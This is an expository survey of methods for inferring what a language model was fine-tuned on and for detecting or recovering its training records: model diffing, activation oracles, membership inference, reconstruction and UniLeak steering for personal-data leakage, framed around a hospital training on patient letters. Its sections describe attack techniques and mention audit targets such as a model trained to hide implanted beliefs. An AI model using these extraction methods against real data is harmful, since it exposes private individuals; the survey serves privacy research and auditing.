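If the hospital's model often mentions insulin, the cause may be the letters or medical text that the base model's developer collected from the web. Examining the fine-tuned model alone isn't enough to tell which. The base model learned from the web text but not from the letters, so subtracting it from the fine-tuned model removes most of what the two models share.

Information theory gives a more exact version. If the letters D had no influence on the base model, splitting up the information as in the proof of the data-processing inequality gives

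I(D;θ_ft|θ_base) = I(D;θ_ft) + I(D;θ_base|θ_ft) ≥ I(D;θ_ft)

Someone who has the base model can therefore learn at least as much about the letters from the fine-tuned weights as someone without it, and usually more.

The analyst can subtract the two models' weights, as WARP does to estimate proportions, or run both models on the same text and subtract their activations. The analyst can also compare features. Barez and colleagues describe a simple baseline, which trains a sparse autoencoder on the base model and uses its features to describe both models. A crosscoder instead learns one shared set of features from the two models together. Crosscoders have worked less well when fine-tuning changes only a small part of a model's behaviour, so *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) gives extra weight to directions that differ between the models. This version isolated the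 features responsible for the new behaviour in ten test models, but it only matched simpler methods that don't use sparse features.

### The Activation Difference Lens

One of the simpler methods is the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced. It needs both models' internals but no text that resembles the fine-tuning data. It has four steps:

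1. The analyst runs both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and records the activations of the middle layer at the first five tokens.
2. For each of the five positions j, the analyst subtracts the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averages over the passages: δ̄ⱼ = average of [h_ft,ⱼ(x) − h_base,ⱼ(x)].
3. The analyst decodes δ̄ⱼ into tokens. One way is to apply the model's own output step to it directly. Another, called Patchscope, inserts a scaled copy of δ̄ⱼ into a prompt that sets up a pattern of repeated tokens, and records which token the model produces next.
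4. The analyst steers the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of δ̄ⱼ to its activations while it answers unrelated questions.

The passages cover many subjects, so the effects of their content largely cancel in the average, leaving a shift that fine-tuning added to the activations regardless of subject.

The team tried this on 33 fine-tuned models, made from seven public models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example that cakes should bake at 450 degrees. Others were trained on bad medical or financial advice, or trained to play a guessing game with a secret word. Depending on the model, 20% to 80% of the top twenty Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the tokens included "stocks" and "investments", and steering made the model answer a request for a joke about a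 barista and a physicist with a pitch for high-growth shares. A model trained only on number sequences, which had given it a preference for cats, produced the tokens "cat" and "kitty", even though the sequences never mentioned cats.

To test whether such clues are useful, the team gave them to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also prompt both the base and the fine-tuned model. A second language model compared the agent's conclusion with the truth and graded it from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 required roughly the right topic, and a 4 required specific details.

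| Agent's information | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| No internals | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent without access to the models' internals did well only on the guessing-game models, which openly play their game. But it used ordinary chat prompts, and later work found that cleverer uses of a model's output do much better.

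The analyst does not need the exact model that the fine-tuning started from either. Developers often release a raw base model and a chat version, and a hospital would probably fine-tune the chat version. Minder and colleagues compared fine-tuned chat models with the raw base model instead, so the difference also included all the chat training. The agent's grades were not significantly different from those it got when the comparison used the chat version.

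### Why narrow data leaves a trace

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every document in the fine-tuning set concerns cakes, the model can lower its loss by shifting its activations towards cakes all the time, whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lies along δ̄ with the corresponding part from the base model:

h̃ = P h_base + (I − P) h_ft, where P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

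If the shift is overfitting, undoing it should make the model worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents and better at predicting ordinary text. All three models tested got worse on the fine-tuning documents, and two got better on ordinary text. The third, Gemma 3 1B, got slightly worse on ordinary text, but replacing its activations along unrelated directions had about the same effect, so this result is little evidence for or against overfitting.

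The explanation suggests making the data less uniform as a defence. The team kept 40,000 synthetic documents and added up to 80,000 passages of web text. Adding only 4,000 passages weakened the trace considerably, and with 40,000, no agent's average grade exceeded 2. The added text also made some models learn the intended facts less well, most of all Llama 3.2 1B. A hospital could try the same with its letters, though its model might then write slightly worse ones.

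Ordinary chat training left little or no trace, presumably because its examples have no topic in common. Models adapted to a broad specialist field fell between chat models and narrowly fine-tuned ones. Minder and colleagues conclude that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically easy test cases for auditing tools. The finding is more worrying for privacy, because the datasets that organisations want to keep private are often narrow, such as fifty thousand letters from one hospital.

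A broad dataset can also leave traces that an average over all text does not show. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, work from the weights alone. For a weight matrix W they split the change that fine-tuning made into separate directions,

W_ft − W_base = Σ σᵢ uᵢvᵢᵀ

where σᵢ measures the size of each part. They keep the twenty largest directions from each of two matrices per layer and measure how strongly a given text activates them. In the chat versions of OLMo, Llama and Qwen, which had gone through broad fine-tuning, they found signs of emphasis on mathematical problems, emoji, Chinese ideological content and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so they could look for the relevant examples there, and they found them. The method also works on fine-tuning that was meant to remove knowledge. In three models trained to forget a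 topic, it flagged between 36% and 95% of queries about that topic, so the attempt to erase the subject had marked it.

### Comparing output probabilities

Two studies from 2026 cast doubt on the protection that mixing gives, and on the need for internals. Both use logits, the scores a model gives to every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. For a token v after a text x, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compute

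Δᵥ(x) = ℓ_ft,ᵥ(x) − ℓ_base,ᵥ(x)

At each of 30 positions in 1,000 web passages, the analyst lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose the most, then finds which tokens appear on the most lists. A token whose score rises from very low to low can still be counted, although the model would almost never output it.

The team, which shares members with the ADL team, repeated the mixing experiment with a small Qwen model trained on the false cake facts. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL at every ratio, including two parts web text to one part cake documents, and helped the agent more. The model still contained traces of the topic that mixing had hidden from ADL.

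They also tested Diff Mining on a harder target, a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Other researchers had trained it to hold 52 strange beliefs about what reward models prefer (reward models score a language model's answers during training), and then to conceal them. Diff Mining's list included tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs, such as "chocolate" for a belief that recipes score higher with chocolate in them. When the team used Spanish text instead of English, colour words moved to the top of the list, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish. But the team already had the list of beliefs to compare with. An auditor without it who saw "Kotlin", the name of a programming language, among the top tokens would know to investigate Kotlin, but would still have to work out that the belief was about one particular kind of Kotlin code.

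Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, recover such details by generating text from the difference. At each step they choose the next token from a distribution in which

log p = (1 + β) log p_ft − β log p_base + constant

so that tokens which fine-tuning made more likely become more likely still. They consider only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the fine-tuned model's favourite, which keeps the text coherent. Generation starts from almost nothing, such as "The" or "In", without the formatting that marks a chat. A language model then summarises fifty such passages.

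The method was graded on twenty of the false-fact models for exact names, numbers and procedures, and it averaged at least 4 out of 5 on sixteen of them. ADL averaged 2.4 under the same grading and did worse than the method on nineteen of the twenty. When β was set to 0, so that the analyst sampled from the fine-tuned model without using the base model, the average grade fell from 4.3 to 3.7 for a model with 1 billion weights and from 3.5 to 1.8 for one with 32 billion. Brzozowski and colleagues think the larger model's general knowledge obscures the fine-tuning data unless the analyst subtracts that knowledge.

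The method needs the next-token probabilities of both models. A chatbot that returns only text does not provide them, but anyone with the weights can compute them. Publishing a fine-tuned model's weights therefore exposes the model to this method, even if nobody inspects its activations.

The generated passages also mentioned a Dr. Elena Rodriguez, whom nobody had meant to implant. She was an expert on baking in one model, on drug approval in another and on Roman concrete in a third. The language model that wrote the synthetic documents had repeatedly invented her. In four of the five document sets, she appeared in 25% to 56% of the documents and in 14% to 48% of the passages generated from the models. If a model were fine-tuned on hospital letters, the name of a consultant who had signed a quarter of them could appear in the same way. In the fifth set, about cake, she appeared in only 0.5%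 of the documents but in 49% of the passages, so a name's frequency in the passages should not be read as its share of the training documents.

Most of what the method recovered had recurred throughout the training documents, and information about a patient who appears in only one letter is much harder to recover. Besides using synthetic documents, the team tested the method on models fine-tuned on four existing datasets of reasoning problems. The method identified each dataset's task and format, and in some cases reproduced the prompt templates and invented names word for word.

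### Asking an activation oracle

Decoded tokens and generated passages still need someone to interpret them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models that answer direct questions instead. An oracle is a copy of the base model with an adapter. The analyst runs the model under study on a prompt, collects its activations vᵢ, and adds each one to a placeholder token inside the oracle, just after the second layer:

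hᵢ′ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as the activation already there. The rest of the oracle's prompt is a question in plain English, such as "What is this person's favorite food?"

The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds. Some ask about instructions that a chatbot received before a conversation. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the third kind, the oracle predicts up to twenty tokens that came before or after the ones whose activations it received. All the activations come from the original model, but the analyst can then use the same oracle, unchanged, on every model fine-tuned from it. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion weights took ten hours on a single high-end processor.

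One test used twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Simple overfitting to a uniform dataset is a less likely explanation for this result, because the word did not occur in the fine-tuning data and 90% of that data was general chat.

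A test called PersonaQA comes closer to the hospital's problem. The team invented 100 people, gave each a country of origin and five preferences, such as a favourite sport and drink, and fine-tuned models on 500 short biographies and interviews per person. They then ran a fine-tuned model on the sentence "My name is" followed by one of the names, and asked the oracle about that person. For the open models, the oracle was right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% when an untrained copy of the model took its place. For Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial model, the oracle was right 35% of the time.

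When the team asked the fine-tuned models about these people directly, the models answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. An outsider would therefore do better to ask the model for any facts it will state openly. The low score may partly reflect how the models stored the facts, since their accuracy fell to near chance when the team rephrased the questions as yes-or-no questions. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the activations may not encode the facts robustly. If a model retrieves a person's favourite food only when a question calls for it, the activations for the name alone may not contain it. Even the low score is a generous estimate of what could be recovered from real records, because few patients appear in 500 documents.

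Oracles also make things up. They always give an answer, and they are not trained to express doubt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists two further problems. Answers are often too vague to be wrong, and an oracle may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that, which adds nothing to reading the text. Better training questions and activations from several layers raised the score on the paper's own benchmark from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance.

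Repeating the question is easier and matters more for privacy. On a secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues then asked ten times and kept an answer only when at least eight of the ten agreed. This left 19.4% of the cases, and the answer was right in 94.3% of them. Someone looking for a damaging fact about any patient, rather than one particular patient, can use this method to keep only the few answers that are very likely to be true.

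An auditor has the opposite problem, because an oracle's failure to report something is weak evidence that it isn't there. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tested whether training an oracle on the activations of the model it will examine improves it. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B to hint at one of five secret words and trained an oracle on each. An oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret word and 35% for oracles trained on the model under examination.

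A simple probe could still identify the word from the failing oracle's own activations, well above chance. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the oracle's fine-tuning from a group of middle layers, the probability of the right word partly recovered. The oracle seems to have learned to leave out whatever was always present in its training. The effect was much smaller for models trained to refuse questions about the word, on which all the oracles did worse. The study also covers only one base model. Still, an evaluator who trains a special oracle for the hospital's model could miss what all the letters have in common.

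### Training a model to describe its own changes

An activation oracle sees what a model computes on one prompt. If a behaviour appears only after a secret trigger, an ordinary prompt may never activate it. Diff Interpretation Tuning, which Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, introduced, works on the whole fine-tuned model instead. The analyst trains an adapter A that, when added to a fine-tuned model, makes it answer a question about its own fine-tuning. The training set consists of n models Mᵢ that the analyst fine-tuned from the same base, each with a known correct answer yᵢ to the question q. Training minimises

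L(A) = −(1/n) Σ log P(yᵢ | q, Mᵢ + A)

This is close to the shadow-model attack, except that the result is a sentence rather than a choice between candidate proportions.

The team first fine-tuned 4,760 models, each to bring up one topic, such as basketball, only when the prompt starts with a secret code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of these models and tested it on the other 100 with the question "What topic were you trained on?" On Qwen3-4B, the answers scored 4.8 out of 5 on average. Another language model, which guessed the topic from each model's answers to twenty ordinary questions, scored 1.4. It did about as well as the adapter only when the questions included the secret code.

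A second experiment fine-tuned each model on 100 news stories written from the same headline, which did not appear in any of them. The adapter again recovered what the stories had in common, and its reconstructed headlines scored 4.2 on Qwen3-4B and 4.6 on Gemma3-4B.

The method transfers poorly. When an adapter trained on topics was tested on headlines, it scored between 1.1 and 1.3, where 1 is the minimum. An adapter trained on headlines did no better on topics. Someone who wanted to examine the hospital's model would first have to fine-tune thousands of models on similar medical data, with a known answer for each.

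The method also could not find the secret codes. A version trained to report the first three digits of the code got none of 100 right on any of five models, which is what random guessing would produce. Goel and colleagues tentatively suggest that a model needs only to recognise the code, which can be much easier than producing it. A program that stores a scrambled version of a password, for example, can check a guess but cannot display the original. If they are right, a model might respond differently to a real patient's hospital number and still not reveal that number under this kind of questioning.

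### Searching for data with the same effect

The methods so far produce descriptions or fragments of the fine-tuning data. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, set out to find a whole dataset that could replace it. Their method, SELECT, searches a large public collection of text for documents that would have pushed the base model towards the fine-tuned one. For a batch B of documents, the aim is to maximise

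Σ ⟨−∇ℓ(x; θ_base), θ_ft − θ_base⟩, summed over the documents x in B

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on a document. The minus sign, which the published formula omits, comes from the training rule. The fine-tuned model supplies any missing labels. For instance, if the hospital had trained a model to sort letters by urgency, the analyst would use that model to label the public documents. Like WARP, SELECT computes gradients at artificial checkpoints between the two models. To save computation, it uses only compressed gradients from the last layer.

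The formula scores each document separately, so applying it directly means picking the documents with the highest scores. These tend to be near-duplicates, and a model trained on them did worse than one trained on a random selection. SELECT therefore adds documents one at a time and keeps a running total of their gradients.

The main test used GPT-2 models fine-tuned on 10,000 examples from each of several collections. SELECT chose 1,000 documents from 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and the team trained a new model on them. On AG News, a dataset with four news topics, the new model reached 80.1% accuracy, compared with 65.6% for training on random passages with the same kind of labels and 88.3% for training on the real data. SELECT closed a smaller share of the gap between random passages and real data on DBpedia, an encyclopedia dataset with fourteen classes (40.2% to 59.9%, against 88.0% with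 the real data), and on film reviews (55.2% to 63.8%, against 80.9%).

But the chosen documents hardly resembled the originals. Their vocabulary overlap with the AG News data was 85.0%, compared with 82.3% for random passages. A measure of the distance in meaning between the two sets fell only from 1.11 to 1.07. In a separate check, replacing the chosen documents with real ones lowered it to about 0.69. In experiments with Llama models and web text, both measures barely changed even though the new model's predictions improved a lot. SELECT finds useful substitutes rather than the original records, so it does not expose the people in the data. It could still hurt a company whose advantage lies in its training data, because a competitor could get part of the benefit without having that data.

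That could change if the analyst's collection contains the real documents. Morris, Yin and colleagues mixed the real AG News examples into the pool, and as their share rose from 10% to about 90%, the selection became more useful and more similar to the original data. They conclude that an adversary may be able to locate leaked training data. The evidence for this is weak, because even a random selection from a pool that is 90% real would look much like the original. A stronger test would compare the share of real documents in the selection with their share of the pool. The risk applies to the hospital only if its letters have already leaked, because SELECT can choose only from documents that the analyst has.

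## Identifying and recovering individual training records

SELECT ranks the documents in an analyst's collection by how useful they would be for training, but this ranking does not show whether the hospital trained on any particular document. Membership inference tests for this, usually by giving higher scores to records that are more likely to have been in the training set. Someone who has no letters to test must reconstruct them, which is much harder.

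### Starting from the loss

Training lowers a model's loss on the text it trains on. The simplest membership test therefore computes a letter's average loss per token and classifies the letter as training data if the loss is below a threshold. But some text is easy to predict even if the model has never seen it. If a routine letter that the model never saw has an average loss of 1.1, and an unusual letter from the training set has 2.4, no single threshold classifies both correctly.

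Better tests correct for how hard the text is. Among those that Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, compare, the most direct uses a second model as a reference:

score(x) = ℓ_ref(x) − ℓ(x)

For the hospital's model, the public base model is a natural reference. Other tests estimate a text's difficulty from how much a standard compression program shrinks it. Min-K% uses only the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities, since a text from the training set should contain few very improbable tokens.

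LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2022, is more thorough and much more expensive. Like Feldman's memorisation score, it compares shadow models trained with the record to shadow models trained without it, but it fits a bell curve to each group's confidence about the record. If c is the confidence of the model under study, the score is

Λ = P(c | trained with the record) / P(c | trained without it)

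Researchers usually report two figures for such tests. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 50%. The other figure is the share of members the test finds when it wrongly flags only a small share of non-members, often 1%. The second matters more to anyone who wants to act on the result. If 100 of 1,000 candidate letters come from the training set, a test that finds 5% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members picks out five members and nine non-members, so most of its positive answers are wrong.

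### What the weights add

All these tests need only the model's output probabilities. Many researchers assumed that access to the weights would add little, partly because of a 2019 proof by Sablayrolles and colleagues. The proof assumes that training on records x₁ to xₙ produces the weights θ with probability

P(θ) ∝ exp(−(1/T) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ))

where T measures how random the training is. Adding one more record x multiplies this by exp(−ℓ(θ; x)/T), apart from a constant that does not depend on θ. The weights therefore affect the odds that x was a member only through the loss on x, and the analyst can compute the loss from the model's output.

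Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, object that ordinary training does not follow this formula, because it takes fairly large steps based on small random batches. They derived a different score, which assumes that the loss is roughly quadratic near its minimum. Besides the loss on the record, it depends mainly on two quantities,

‖H⁻¹g‖² and (H⁻¹G) · (H⁻¹g)

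Here g is the gradient on the record, G is the gradient on the rest of the training data, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Roughly, the first quantity measures how far the record would move the weights, and the second measures whether it would move them in the same direction as the other records would. Neither can be computed from the model's output alone.

The team compared the resulting white-box attack with LiRA on three small datasets. On shopping records, the white-box attack had an AUROC of 70.3%, compared with 64.4% for LiRA, and found 13.7% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 4.7% for LiRA. It was slightly ahead on pictures of clothes (59.4% to 57.8%) and behind on handwritten digits (54.2% to 56.8%). The plain loss test scored between 50% and 53% on all three datasets.

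The comparison isn't quite fair to LiRA, because the white-box attack also assumes that the analyst knows every other record in the training set. Suri and colleagues tried to separate this advantage from access to the weights, using a smaller version of the shopping data. Their attack scored 79.1%, and a black-box attack with the same knowledge of the other records scored 73.7%, so they attribute the difference to access to the weights. But LiRA scored 76.7% in that test without using the other records, which suggests that their black-box control was not strong. Their own attack did much worse when they dropped the assumption that the analyst knows the other records. The attack also needs H, which has one entry for every pair of weights. The networks in these tests had at most a few dozen neurons in a hidden layer. For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 64 billion billion entries.

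A later method avoids H. Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2025), in *ImpMIA*, concede that earlier white-box attacks still lagged behind the best black-box ones at low false-positive rates. They point out, though, that LiRA and similar attacks depend on shadow models, so the analyst needs to know the training settings and have data from the same source. Their own attack needs only the weights and a pool of candidate records. It relies on a theoretical result about certain classifiers. Once such a network classifies all its training examples correctly, further training brings its weights close to a weighted sum of gradients:

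θ ≈ Σ λᵢ gᵢ

In this equation, gᵢ is the gradient of the margin for example i, where the margin is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The analyst computes gᵢ for every candidate and solves for the coefficients λᵢ. A large coefficient indicates that the candidate was in the training data. If the network has more weights than there are candidates, and no gradient is a linear combination of the others, the equation has at most one exact solution.

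Golbari and colleagues report that this method beats competing black-box and white-box methods on three image datasets when the analyst knows nothing about the training procedure. It remains competitive when the pool contains only a tenth of the training set. The weights therefore seem to help most when the analyst lacks other information, much as Wen and colleagues found for reconstruction attacks. All of this evidence comes from classifiers. Language models rarely predict every training token correctly, so the theory behind the equation does not directly apply to them.

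### Attention patterns, and the problem of dates

Membership is harder to detect in language models, which retain little about most of the text they train on. Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) note in *G-Drift MIA* that many published tests do little better than guessing when members and non-members come from the same source.

In *AttenMIA*, Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026) look for a stronger signal in the attention weights. For each token, an attention head computes weights that add up to 1 and determine how much information the token takes from each position in the text. Researchers often display these weights to explain a model's behaviour. AttenMIA measures how the attention pattern changes from one layer to the next, and how it responds when the analyst drops tokens, replaces them or puts an unrelated passage in front. A small neural network learns from labelled examples which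 combinations of these measurements indicate membership. A 2026 survey, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, describes an earlier method, memTrace, that used attention patterns together with other internal signals.

On WikiMIA, a standard benchmark, AttenMIA reached an AUROC of 99.6% with 32-token passages and a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 67.6% for the plain loss test. At a 1% false-positive rate, AttenMIA found 87.9% of the passages that were in the training data.

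But WikiMIA's members are older Wikipedia pages, and its non-members are pages about events that happened after the models' training data ended. Someone who had never used the model could sort many of them by their dates and names. A classifier trained on labelled examples from such a benchmark may learn to recognise recent subjects instead of membership. Yin and colleagues cite three earlier studies that found this problem in tests of language models. One of them, by Das and colleagues, is titled *Blind baselines beat membership inference attacks for foundation models*. A blind baseline sorts the texts without consulting the model.

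Zaree and colleagues also used MIMIR, which takes both members and non-members from the Pile, the public corpus used to train the Pythia models, so the two groups differ much less in date. On MIMIR, AttenMIA scored 73% to 74% on Wikipedia text and 66% to 71% on general web pages, compared with 62% to 64% and 52% to 54% for a test based on the model's output probabilities. The score of RECALL, a rival black-box method that measures how a passage's probability changes when unrelated text comes first, fell further, from 91.6% on WikiMIA to an average of 56% on MIMIR with the same Pythia model of 6.9 billion weights. Attention signals do improve results on MIMIR, but by far less than the WikiMIA figures suggest.

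Even on MIMIR, some results are suspiciously good. AttenMIA scored 99% to 100% on computer code, and the score was still 99% when the team repeated the test on Pythia models trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates. They conclude that removing duplicates is a weak defence, but the test may instead be detecting some difference between the two sets of files other than memorisation. Repetition is a main cause of memorisation, so a test that detects memorisation should do worse once the duplicates are gone.

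The explanations for why the method works are also unsettled. In one place, Zaree and colleagues expect members' attention patterns to shift more than non-members' when the text changes. In another, they expect members' patterns to be more stable. *G-Drift MIA* contains a similar contradiction. Its method changes the weights in one small step that makes the model worse at predicting a candidate, then measures how far the activations move. In their abstract, Ranjan and colleagues describe this movement as smaller for members, but in their introduction they describe it as stronger. A trained classifier can use a difference in either direction, and would work equally well with one unrelated to membership.

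Their test makes such a difference likely. They fine-tuned three models on question-and-answer pairs until the models had strongly memorised them. The non-members were facts from after the models' training period and questions with plausible but wrong answers. Any model that has learned the capital of France will respond differently to "Paris" and "Lyon", whichever appeared in its fine-tuning data.

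AttenMIA is also limited in practice because the analyst needs texts known to be in the training set to train the classifier. A patient with one letter doesn't have them, but a clinic that supplied some of the hospital's letters might.

### Training a copy to reconstruct the text

Yin and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the one behind SELECT, use a more active method called ADRA. It trains a copy of the model to reconstruct a candidate text and measures how well the copy succeeds. The idea is that a little more training reveals traces of the text that ordinary questions do not.

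It builds on a simpler method that needs only text output. The analyst gives the model the first half of a passage, samples many continuations, and counts how many words and phrases they share with the real second half. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) reports that this can match or beat tests that use hidden states or probabilities. ADRA adds reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely:

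1. The copy writes 32 continuations of the candidate's opening.
2. A program compares each continuation with eight possible endings, which are the real one and seven taken from other candidates.
3. The reward is the similarity to whichever ending matches best.
4. After 30 to 200 rounds of this, the analyst samples new continuations and uses their similarity to the real ending as the membership score.

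The seven false endings are there because rewarding similarity to the real ending alone would simply teach the copy the text. With several endings to choose from, a model that has seen the passage before should drift towards the real one. The refined version, ADRA+, starts from an estimate p, based on token probabilities, that the text is a member, and uses the reward

r = p · (best match among all eight) + (1 − p) · (best match among the seven false ones)

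The table gives AUROC for seven tests. "Sampling" is the simpler method, which needs no training, and the last column gives the best result from the tests on token probabilities.

| Test | How non-members differ from members | ADRA+ | Sampling | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Published later | 78.4% | 73.6% | 63.3% |
| Hard Wikipedia test | Versions of articles from another date | 60.6% | 54.3% | 50.6% |
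| Olmo 3, arXiv papers | Published later | 92.4% | 81.5% | 71.1% |
| AIME competition problems | Set in a later year | 85.9% | 72.7% | 78.3% |
| Olympiad problems | Chosen at random | 70.5% | 59.5% | 70.3% |
| Tulu 3, multilingual instructions | Left out of the training mix | 66.5% | 61.3% | 68.0% |
| Tulu 3, chatbot conversations | Left out of the training mix | 65.6% | 56.9% | 66.2% |

The highest score comes from the test with a wide gap in time, where the members date from April 2023 or earlier and the non-members appeared at least twenty months later. Olmo 3 is a fully open model, so the team could check which papers it had trained on. However, a model may find an older paper easier to reconstruct even if that paper was not in its training data, because other documents discussed the same ideas, while a recent paper may concern a method that no training document mentioned. When the team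 tested paraphrased copies of the papers, ADRA+ still scored 90.3%. That could mean the model had learned the papers' content instead of their wording, but we would expect the same result if the age of the subject explains much of the score.

The tests without an obvious time gap support the same conclusion. In the last three rows, ADRA+ does about as well as the token-probability test, which in each case is the simple comparison with a reference model. Each Tulu 3 run used only 64 members and 64 non-members, so a single score near 66% has a standard error of about five points. Even with scores averaged over several runs, differences of one or two points mean little. ADRA+ clearly beats sampling in these rows, and it doesn't need a reference model. On paraphrased olympiad problems, it also beat the reference comparison, 68.5% to 60.1%. For the hospital, whose base model is public, the reference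 comparison would probably reveal almost as much as ADRA+.

The hard Wikipedia test falls between these cases. It pairs versions of articles from different dates to reduce differences in subject. Three of the four token-probability tests scored between 44% and 46%, which is below chance, so some difference between the two sets may remain. ADRA+ reached 60.6%, which is evidence of a signal the passive tests missed, but a patient could not rely on it to determine whether a particular letter was in the training data.

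Yin and colleagues also tested models that had learned from the written reasoning of another AI system. When that system was DeepSeek-R1, ADRA without the refinement scored 98.4%. The non-members in that test were answers to the same questions by Google's Gemini. A model trained on DeepSeek's answers will tend to write like DeepSeek, so the test may have detected DeepSeek's style more than individual records.

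ADRA requires the ability to train the model. Outsiders seldom have the weights of a commercial service, as *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) points out, so they have to work with text alone. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, estimate word probabilities from the text a model returns. Across GPT-5-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku, they identified an average of 42% of members at a 5% false-positive rate. The developers of these models do not publish their training sets, so testers must infer which texts were members, often from dates.

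### Rebuilding records from the weights alone

All these tests start with a candidate. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, showed that small image classifiers can give up training images to someone who has none. They used the same kind of equation as ImpMIA, which came later, but treated the images as unknown too. For a network Φ that sorts images into two classes, labelled yᵢ = 1 and yᵢ = −1, they searched for images xᵢ and coefficients λᵢ that minimise

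‖θ − Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)‖²

with penalties for negative coefficients and impossible pixel values. The gradient here is taken with respect to the weights. The search starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the gradients of the invented images add up to the real weights.

One of their networks learned to separate animals from vehicles using 500 small colour photos. Each photo has 3,072 pixel values, so there were about 1.5 million unknowns, and each of the network's roughly 4 million weights gave one equation. The search recovered dozens of noisy but close matches to real training images. It can recover only images near the boundary between the two classes, because all others have a coefficient of zero in the theory.

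The conditions favoured reconstruction. The team trained the networks for a million passes through the data and started them from unusually small weights, which improved the reconstructions. They also ran the search 100 times with different settings and picked the best results by comparing them with the real training images. An attacker would not have those images, and would be left with many noisy candidates and no sure way to tell which were real. More training data made reconstruction harder.

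The theory also limits what anyone can conclude from a match with the weights. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (Wynne, 2025) gives a minimal example. Fitting a straight line to the points (0,0) and (1,1) gives the same result, f(x) = x, as fitting one to (1,1) and (2,2), so nobody can tell from the line which pair produced it.

In *No Prior, No Leakage*, Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for the networks that Haim and colleagues attacked. A training image x with a positive coefficient can be replaced with two images on either side of it, x + αv and x − βv. If both activate the same neurons as x and fall in the same class, the equation still holds with suitable coefficients. If the training images do not span the whole space of possible images, such splits can move arbitrarily far from the real data, so an attacker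 without prior knowledge has infinitely many equally good answers. Refael and colleagues also find that reconstruction becomes less reliable as the network gets closer to the state the theory describes. Haim and colleagues had found that longer training improved their reconstructions, but their search used some knowledge of the data, such as the range of pixel values.

This is less reassuring for the hospital than it may seem. An attacker would already know a lot about the records, because they are letters written by doctors in a certain language and a standard format. The proof also shifts records by continuous amounts, and shifting a real letter slightly usually doesn't produce another sensible letter.

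For now, the better protection is that the method has hardly scaled. Later work extended it to classifiers with more than two classes and to networks built on top of a pretrained one, but Golbari and colleagues still describe it as limited to a few thousand examples and mostly to simple fully connected networks. *Data Reconstruction* (2026) calls the method's theoretical foundations incomplete and confirms that models trained on fewer samples are more exposed. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) reports better reconstructions from wider networks, with an illustration that uses 100 data points. None of these studies rebuilds the training text of a large language model from its weights. For some simpler models, the weights may not be necessary. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) reconstructs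 training data from only the outputs of kernel methods, an older family of models that make predictions by comparing an input with the training examples.

### Directions that bring out personal data

Language models can leak records more easily than image classifiers because they write text. Attackers usually exploit this with prompts alone. *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* (Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) combines prompts with steering to make models leak personally identifiable information (PII). It identifies directions in a model's activations that make the model more likely to output names, email addresses or phone numbers, whatever the prompt. The method, UniLeak, needs the model's weights but no training data or real personal details.

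The team tested three models on two collections of documents and counted only details that matched the training data. The largest gain from steering came with a Llama model with 8 billion weights and the Enron emails, where the strongest prompting method extracted 38,411 personal names alone and 51,810 with steering. Prompting with steering found largely different records from prompting alone, so an auditor who uses only prompts may miss many of the records that steering helps find.

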